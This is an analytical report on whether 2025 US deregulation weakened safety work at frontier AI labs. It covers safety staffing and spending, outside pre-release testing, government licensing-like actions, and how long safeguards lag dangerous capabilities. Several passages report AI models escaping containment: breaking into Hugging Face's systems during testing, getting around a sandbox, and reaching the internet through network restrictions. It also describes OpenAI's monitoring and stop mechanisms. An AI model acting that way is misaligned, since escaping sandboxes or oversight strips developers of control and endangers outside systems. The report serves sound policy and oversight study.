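Research papers provide the longest data series. In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke 2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's paper index, which starts in 2023. Finke used an AI model to classify each item as safety or non-safety work by its title, then fitted a curve to estimate how safety's share of each company's publications changed over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly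 at Anthropic.

If weaker federal pressure had drawn researchers away from safety, the share should have fallen at most companies from 2025 onward. Finke found no such pattern. Anthropic's decline also seems to have begun too early to fit this explanation, since Finke traces the company's reputation for safety mainly to its work from around 2023. These findings seem to be mild evidence against the hypothesis.

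The method is too weak to support much more than that. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying a single post could move a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. Finke counted each post equally, whether it described a week's work or a year's. A reader of the cross-posted version pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched. The apparent decline at Anthropic may therefore result partly from where the company puts its posts.

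Another reader objected that developers rarely publish research that improves their frontier models. Even a researcher who collected every public paper could therefore mistake growing secrecy for growing concern about safety. Suppose a company carries out 20 safety studies and 80 capability studies. If it publishes all of them, safety makes up 20% of its papers. If it keeps 60 of the capability studies secret, safety's share rises to 50%, although the company has done no more safety work.

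The same reader argued that Google DeepMind's many papers on other sciences make it look less focused on safety than it is. Safety's share of the work on frontier models alone would be a better measure, but hardly any of the information needed to calculate it is public.

### Money and computing power

Headcount covers only part of the cost of safety work. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A company could therefore keep all its safety researchers and still weaken their work by giving them fewer chips.

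Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration filing, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and the responsible development of AI. The duty does not specify how much the company must spend on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That is a reasonable concern about what Anthropic promises investors, but the wording of a share offering is a poor guide to safety spending, because a company that wants to look like an ordinary business may spend more on safety than it advertises.

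Some versions of this indicator compare safety spending with revenue, which would make almost any fast-growing company look negligent. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while its personnel costs were about six times as high. A safety payroll that grew at the same rate as all other salaries would therefore have shrunk by more than half relative to revenue.

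Payroll figures are hard to interpret even by themselves. Stock-based compensation accounted for $1.9 billion, or nearly three-quarters, of the increase in Anthropic's personnel costs. The company linked the rise to a larger workforce, but stock awards also cost more when shares gain value. A safety budget could therefore grow without funding any additional work.

Computing power may be scarcer than staff or money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, and he expects it to need more. A company in this position can afford to hire safety researchers, but the chips they use leave fewer for product teams.

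The largest public figure for safety's use of computing comes from OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported the company's estimate in August 2026, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. At 20%, monitoring would use about a sixth of the combined computing for itself and the work it covers. This suggests that safety takes more than a trivial share of OpenAI's computing, though the share depends on how much of that computing the monitoring covers. The estimate also leaves out safety research.

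The estimate is also weak evidence about the effects of the 2025 deregulation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the new safeguards to a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and to signs that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Both developments came after federal policy began to change again in spring 2026. They show that an accident or a large gain in capabilities can raise safety spending without a new rule.

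Promises of resources can overstate a developer's safety effort, so they deserve less weight than actual spending. In 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never gave the team the resources it had promised.

AI agents can make up for a fall in safety's share of staff only if they speed up safety research more than other research. A developer with a shrinking safety team could plausibly say that agents now do part of the work, but the same agents also help the people who make models more capable. It seems at least as likely that agents speed up safety research less, since capability gains are often easy to score automatically, while a model that seems safe may just be good at passing tests.

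Automation may also create more safety work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that developers may have to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). A safety team that stayed the same size could then fall behind even if its tools improved.

### Dissolved teams, resignations and dismissals

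OpenAI has dissolved at least three teams with safety-related responsibilities. *Three AI Labs* reports that the superalignment team ended in May 2024 and the AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The third, Mission Alignment, ended in February 2026 after 16 months. According to Intelligibberish, its job was to ensure that OpenAI's work benefited humanity. Its seven employees moved to other parts of the company, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist."

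Two of these three decisions came while Biden's order was still in force, so the series isn't evidence that deregulation made such decisions more common. Mission Alignment must also have started around when AGI Readiness ended, so this looks more like repeated reorganization than a steady retreat. Critics can fairly reply that repeated reorganization is itself harmful because it interrupts long projects. But we can learn little from a team's closure without knowing what its members do next. Seven people might have more influence inside product teams than in a separate group, or they might stop doing safety work altogether.

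Resignations attract more attention, but they are also weak evidence. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that several safety researchers had publicly left leading AI companies within a week, including Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic. Sharma wrote of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most," according to Intelligibberish. His statement is more informative than his departure alone, but competition could create the same pressures under any federal policy.

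News reports cover prominent departures but rarely mention their replacements. Resignations also increase as a company grows. If employees remain equally likely to quit each year, a company that becomes five times as large will have about five times as many resignations. Some of the best-known departures do not involve safety staff. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, whose post about leaving Anthropic in September 2026 received 159 million views. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so the departure very slightly raised the share of Anthropic's employees who work on safety.

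The most disputed case came in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not describe the violations in more detail.

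The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests first. Korbak reported being told that he or she was dismissed for how he or she had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The letter also warned that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

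The public record does not show which account is right. If OpenAI's is accurate, the case is almost no evidence about the company's commitment to safety, since a company can enforce confidentiality and still fund safety work generously. If the researchers' account is accurate, the case is evidence of a serious problem that would not show up in a headcount. Three people are only about 1.5% of a safety staff of 200, but their dismissal could make many of the others reluctant to raise concerns. The dismissals came after the period when the 2025 policy was in effect, and neither side blamed federal policy in the statements Chan reports.

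Staff numbers do not show how much authority a safety team has, which may matter more. A team of 20 that can delay a release might protect the public better than a team of 200 whose advice managers can ignore. Constantin's report that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 suggests that safety concerns could still stop valuable work there, but the dismissals two months later raise doubts about how freely employees could voice those concerns.

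### Disclosures that would fix the measure

Developers could make this indicator far more useful by publishing the following figures under shared definitions:

- full-time equivalent staff in alignment research, dangerous-capability testing, misuse prevention and the security of model weights, with each group listed separately;
- the number of technical staff who work on frontier models, so that growth in sales doesn't distort the share;
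- the computing power that goes to safety research, to monitoring and to everything else, including the AI agents that carry out research;
- how often safety staff asked managers to delay or change a release, and how often managers agreed.

Separate categories would let critics and defenders use their own definitions of safety. They would also make relabeling easier to spot, because a jump in one category would coincide with a drop in another. An outside auditor could check the figures against payroll records and computing logs. If companies reported confidentially, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes, officials would need to publish the range across companies as well as industry totals, because totals alone would hide a developer like xAI.

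Companies would also need to publish figures for 2023 and 2024. They could probably reconstruct much of this from old payroll data and organization charts, but that gets harder each year as teams dissolve and job titles change. If the share of frontier technical staff working on safety was stable through 2024 and then fell at most developers in 2025, that would be real evidence for the hypothesis. The evidence would be stronger if the share fell most at companies that had made few safety commitments of their own. If the decline began in 2023, or appeared only at the companies with the fastest-growing sales, competition and growth would be better explanations.

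## Do outside testers see models before release?

Outside testers have access to more companies' models before release than they did before the deregulation. The US government had testing agreements with two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in January 2025, and with five by May 2026. Outside testing matters because a developer has a commercial reason to interpret ambiguous results in its own favor, and because government experts know things about weapons and hacking that companies don't. But an agreement can give testers a month with a model or only two days, and they may have no way to act on what they find.

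### Scoring access

Access has at least five parts, and one can improve while another gets worse. The scale below scores each part from 0 to 2.

| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No outside test | Outside tests only after release | Outside tests before release |
| Time before release | Under a week | One to four weeks | More than four weeks |
| Version | Only the finished model, with full safeguards | A version with some safeguards reduced | Both the finished model and one without safeguards |
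| Publication | Nobody publishes the results | Only the developer publishes them | The tester publishes its own report |
| Power to delay | Nobody outside the company can delay release | Officials can, without published criteria | Officials can, under published criteria |

Industry-wide coverage is the share of frontier models that outsiders test before release, while coverage for a single model is simply whether they tested it.

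Testers need a version of the model with reduced safeguards to measure its dangerous abilities, and the finished version to find out how well the safeguards work. A finished model may refuse to explain how to make a pathogen even if it is capable of doing so, and an attacker who gets around the safeguards could use that capability.

A high score on one part can't make up for a zero on another. For example, a developer is free to ignore testers who have a month with a model but cannot publish their findings or delay its release.

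### The US government's testers

The 2024 agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer.

Both agreements remained in place after the change of administration. After the institute became CAISI, it renegotiated them to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. The xAI agreement may be the most valuable, since xAI has only two or three safety staff and can do little testing of its own.

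According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This helps because a nuclear weapons specialist with a security clearance can ask questions that a company's own testers may not know to ask.

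By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That is roughly two a month since the 2024 agreements, but the count doesn't show what share of models CAISI tested. The total seems to include tests after release, and NIST did not list the models, so CAISI could have tested every important release once or a few models many times.

Information about the program then became harder to find. Rozen of Reuters reported on May 11 that the Commerce Department had removed details of the new agreements from its website. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. Senator Budd urged the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research (Office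 of Senator Budd, 2026). The administration's own 2027 budget request included $5 million for work that covers "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models," according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

CAISI is also small. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The institute estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or anything else.

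| Annual funding | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $15 million | CAISI's funding in fiscal year 2026 |
| $20 million | Level in the AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress estimate for a minimal version of CAISI |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress estimate for all of CAISI's tasks under the Action Plan |
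| Just under $90 million | The UK institute's funding, at almost six times CAISI's |

The 2027 budget request would nearly double CAISI's funding and add 34 positions for AI work at NIST, while cutting NIST as a whole by more than half. This is evidence against the idea that the administration wanted to underfund AI testing. But the Institute for Progress notes that officials prepared the request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a large jump in hacking ability, so even the higher figure may be too low.

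Staffing is less reassuring. In spring 2026, a NIST careers page listed CAISI's chemical and biological team and its cyber team as not hiring. The teams may have been full, but an organization that small probably had room to grow. Its leadership was even less stable. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios reported, and NIST's director took over as acting director, according to CyberScoop.

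Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the center has some of the best technical staff in Washington but little authority. Nobody in the government or at the companies has to act on its findings. Nobody had to act on the institute's findings under Biden either, so the deregulation didn't take this power away. The lack of authority mattered more in 2026 because other officials had begun to decide which models companies could release.

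### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text, which sets up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models exceed it. These are "covered frontier models."
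2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," which might include banks or power companies.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defenses before attackers have it.

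Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the terms. The period ends when trusted partners get the model rather than when the public does, which could leave more time for testing. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation.

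Participation is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the dangers.

The criteria are narrow. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help a novice make a pathogen or was unusually good at deceiving its supervisors. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, but the order gives the most institutional weight to hacking, and the government may focus its attention there too.

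The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that the public has no chance to comment on the threshold. There is a good reason to keep the test secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it and attackers could learn what the government finds most worrying. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating what share of covered models the government has tested, because they don't know which models are covered.

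The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Their review would provide a second opinion while keeping the test secret, but it would slow the process.

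### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details with developers. The agencies finished in early August, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The administration then declined to publish the framework. It is not classified, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The companies at a White House meeting on August 4 agreed to the arrangement (Fortune, 2026). The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

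Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who described its text to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This lets testers examine the safeguards that customers will face, but leaves developers little time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch.

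From the standpoint of catastrophic risk, the framework's most surprising feature is that it excludes open models. Testing before release is more important for open-weight models than for closed ones because developers can't recall them after release. The exclusion may matter little in practice if the most capable American models stay closed, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to give their models to an American intelligence agency anyway. It would matter more if an American company released an open model with abilities close to the frontier.

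In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

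### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those who work for Anthropic. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure it complied. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

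According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. In the case it reviewed, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the suspension was a sensible precaution.

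Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets Commerce privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to particular Chinese buyers, but a ban on access by all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented.

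Commerce ended the suspension in stages, first clearing Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026) and then lifting the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

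At the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners on June 26. Officials approved a broad launch on July 8.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that the voluntary program works as licensing in practice. It argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that a company that has watched a rival lose access to its market will treat a government request as an order. The Center is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches much the same conclusion.

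A separate Just Security article takes the opposite view of the law, arguing that the president cannot create a licensing system without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is a good answer to the claim that Executive Order 14409 itself requires licenses. It is less persuasive about what companies experienced, because Commerce was able to stop sales under an export law without invoking the order. In June and July 2026, two leading developers had to wait for officials before selling their newest models widely. "De facto licensing" fairly describes those two cases, but they don't establish how officials will treat later models.

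Whether officials base delays on test results matters more for catastrophic risk. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension, but that its findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers. An official who can stop a release without good evidence may stop a harmless model and approve a dangerous one. The ban on foreign nationals could also have denied access to some of the people best able to study the models, including any foreign safety researchers at Anthropic.

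### British and private testers

Some outside testers exist independently of US policy, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit. Developers voluntarily let both examine models. If federal rules had been the main reason companies accepted outside scrutiny, these testers should have lost access once the rules ended.

The British institute kept some access. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, alongside the US government and private groups, and Anthropic reported thousands of hours of testing in total. According to Transformer, the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. Transformer also found that the developers' safety reports for Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities found by British testers and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the British government was contributing more visibly to the safety of American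 models than the US government was, although CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

US policy could still affect that arrangement. Anthropic described the June suspension as covering all foreigners, which would include the British institute's staff. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

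In July, some private testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. If a thorough evaluation required 10,000 attempts at various tasks and the limit allowed 500 a day, the work would take 20 days, and a tester with five days could complete only a quarter of it.

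Limited funding makes the shortage of time worse. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a realistic test of hacking ability would use serious software flaws that nobody has made public, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 7% to 13% of CAISI's annual funding.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these difficulties to testers' dependence on companies. Because access is voluntary, he said, "you have to stay on their good side." A tester who complains about a short deadline or publishes an embarrassing result could get less access next time. So METR's formal independence doesn't guarantee that it can criticize companies freely.

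The testimony is worrying, but it is weak evidence about the deregulation. Axios does not give the number of days for particular models, so it is unclear when the periods began to shrink. The pace of releases and the cost of computing could have shortened them under any federal policy. Biden's order had required companies to report test results to the government, but not to admit outside testers.

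### A model from 2024 and one from 2026

Comparing two Anthropic models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5, makes the changes easier to see. The US and UK institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and they published a joint report about four weeks after the release.

| Part | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), 2024 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
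| Coverage | 2: two government institutes tested it | 2: the US government, the UK institute and private groups tested it |
| Time before release | Unknown | 1 or 2: testing took place over "weeks" |
| Version | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publication | 2: the institutes published their own report | 1: Anthropic published findings, but CAISI had to pause its reports |
| Power to delay | 0 | 1: officials suspended access after release, without published criteria |

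Both models score 4 out of 6 on the comparable parts, but for different reasons. The government had more power over the model in 2026 than in 2024, but its testers told the public less. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well officials use that power, which is harder to judge with less published evidence.

The scores also reveal large gaps in the available information. CAISI's general statement about reduced safeguards doesn't establish which version of Fable 5 it received. The figure for time could also hide large differences, since one tester may have had a month and another a weekend. Developers could settle both points without revealing commercial secrets by stating in each model's safety report who tested it, on which dates and with which safeguards.

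Anthropic alone is a poor sample, and it was among the first companies to sign an agreement with the US testing institute. xAI had no such agreement in 2024, so a comparison of its models might show a larger gain.

### Which way the evidence points

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their outside testing agreements in 2025. A lapse would have been more likely if deregulation had made developers less willing to admit outside testers. Suppose there was a 60% chance that both agreements would survive if the policy had weakened the companies' incentives, and a 90% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.67, so someone who was 50% confident that the incentives had weakened would become 40% confident. This is modest evidence against the simple claim that deregulation ended outside testing.

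The number of companies with publicly announced agreements stayed at two from January 2025 until spring 2026. It rose to five in May 2026, but federal policy was already changing by then, so the increase is weaker evidence about the deregulation than it looks. The earlier period best fits the view that the deregulation hardly affected access. There is little support for the view that lighter rules improved testing, because the improvement came only after the government had become more involved.

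Critics say that counting companies is the wrong measure because the government now focuses on hacking, keeps its results secret and relies on companies to volunteer. They are partly right about scope, since the new order sets a threshold only for hacking, although CAISI's own work is broader. The secrecy is a clear loss compared with 2024, but the pause in public reports began in June 2026, so it can't be an effect of the 2025 measures alone. Voluntary testing is a serious weakness, but it predates the deregulation, because the 2024 agreements were voluntary too.

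Even a better count of agreements would not capture the harm a model can cause before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, argued that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm" and that a capable model with bad aims could act during training or internal tests. On that view, a 30-day review of a nearly finished model comes too late, and outsiders need access while the developer is still training it.

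## How soon do safeguards follow dangerous capabilities?

Developers have usually had safeguards ready on the day they released a model with a dangerous new ability. When a model acquired such an ability during internal use, some safeguards came later. Neither pattern shows whether the 2025 deregulation made a difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reported their first crossings of the relevant thresholds after January 2025, so there is no earlier delay to compare with the later ones. In April 2025, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still described the company's most advanced models as too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking, even without safeguards.

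### Three dates and two intervals

Measuring the delay for any dangerous ability requires three dates:

- the ability date, when a model first has the ability;
- the safeguard date, when adequate safeguards protect that model;
- the open-weight date, when a model that anyone can download matches it.

The developer's delay is the time from the ability date to the safeguard date. The protected period runs from the safeguard date to the open-weight date. During that time, safeguards on closed models can still keep the ability away from most attackers, and software companies can fix flaws that the model can find.

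Suppose a model becomes able to break into well-defended networks on March 1. Its developer finishes adequate safeguards on May 1, and an open-weight model gains the same ability on September 1. The delay is two months and the protected period is four. If the developer had taken until October, there would have been no protected period.

All three dates are hard to observe. A company that tests for an ability every two months could record the ability date up to two months late, which would make its delay look shorter. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound because better tools may later reveal more ability in the same model. The open-weight date depends on which tests count as a match, and the safeguard date depends on what "adequate" means.

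An ability can also have two safeguard dates, one during development and one at release. Before release, the main dangers are that someone steals the model, an employee misuses it or it escapes human control. After release, customers can misuse it too. OpenAI's policy therefore has two thresholds. A "High" ability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model with such an ability. A "Critical" ability creates a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while developing the model.

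### Thresholds met at release

The table uses the dates on which developers recognized an ability, because the true ability dates are unknown.

| Model and ability | Where the developer met the threshold | Ability recognized | Safeguards | Open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: help with chemical or biological weapons | At release | May 22, 2025, as a precaution | Same day | Unknown |
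| ChatGPT agent: "High" in biology | At release | July 17, 2025, as a precaution | Same day | Unknown |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: "High" in hacking | At release | February 5, 2026 | Same day | June 2026, on short tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview: exploiting software flaws | Before general release | April 2026 | Restricted access in April, safeguards for general use on June 9 | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra: "Critical" in hacking | During internal use | August 7, 2026 | Between August 18 and October 1, depending on the standard | Unknown |

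Anthropic turned on the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards set out in its policy when it launched Claude Opus 4. These safeguards combine tighter security for the model's weights with measures against weapons-related misuse. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could not rule this out. OpenAI took the same precaution eight weeks later for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks.

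OpenAI began preparing before it gave its first "High" ratings for biology and hacking. It outlined stronger safeguards for biology in June 2025 (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026) and gave its first "High" rating in biology the next month. On December 10, 2025, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk and was training them for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for hacking eight weeks later.

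A delay of zero days is weak evidence that safeguards were built quickly. OpenAI's policy forbids releasing a "High" model without safeguards, and the company itself rates the model, judges the safeguards and picks the release date. The delay would be zero whether the safeguards took a week or a year to build. Slow work would postpone the launch, which outsiders could easily attribute to something else. All three same-day cases occurred while the 2025 deregulation policy was in effect, but they would probably look the same whether or not that policy had weakened developers' incentives, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

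Claude Mythos Preview is more informative because Anthropic announced the ability before it had safeguards for general use. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organizations, which could use it to secure their own software. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay was about two months, or closer to three if the safeguards became adequate only on June 30, when the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5.

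The restriction on Mythos Preview was a safeguard, and possibly a strong one, since a criminal can't misuse a model that only vetted organizations can reach. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, although its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. A safety team that had planned around that trend would have had about seven months less to prepare than it expected. The delay between dangerous capabilities and safeguards could therefore have grown in 2026 even at a company working as hard on safeguards as before.

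### Astra and the pauses at OpenAI

On the night of August 6, 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had a "Critical" ability in hacking. A model qualifies as "Critical" if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

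OpenAI's policy for a "Critical" model is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "Critical" standard. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. It also moved tests into isolated environments, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent. Whether this satisfied the policy is debatable, because the finding was still provisional, but the instruction to halt is plain and some Astra training and testing was running under the new rules by August 18.

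On that date OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. The company had earlier suspended internal use of another model after it got around its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

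OpenAI also said that until that summer it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

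OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating in *Path to Astra* on September 1. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, in tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned a broad release, but that only a small group of testers could use the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI published its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on September 3.

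Less than three weeks later, an agent in a training run got through OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company had argued that training was safe partly because models could not access the live internet. OpenAI acknowledged that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions," according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on October 1, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

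The length of the delay depends on which of these events counts as adequate protection. Counting from August 7, the delay was 11 days if the controls OpenAI described on August 18 were adequate, 27 days if they became adequate with the system card, and 55 days if protection was adequate only once training resumed on October 1. The 55-day figure applies to OpenAI's most capable models as a group, since the agent that reached the internet was a research model. The longest delay is five times the shortest, so a researcher could report almost any trend by changing the standard from one model to the next.

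Like OpenAI's spending on monitoring, these delays came too late to be good evidence about the deregulation. They do support Hobbhahn's point that a model can cause harm before its release. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and European Union law, applies to its released models and only sometimes to models it uses internally.

By November OpenAI had set out separate protections for research, staff use and public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a review before a model moves between these stages. It also describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. People still have to notice the problem and give the order, so the full response could take much longer.

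### The missing standard for "adequate"

Safety policies specify which capabilities require action, but they rarely define adequate protection. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A group of its own safety leaders judges whether safeguards meet this standard, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's advice. The policy lists examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI cautions that the list is not a definitive checklist.

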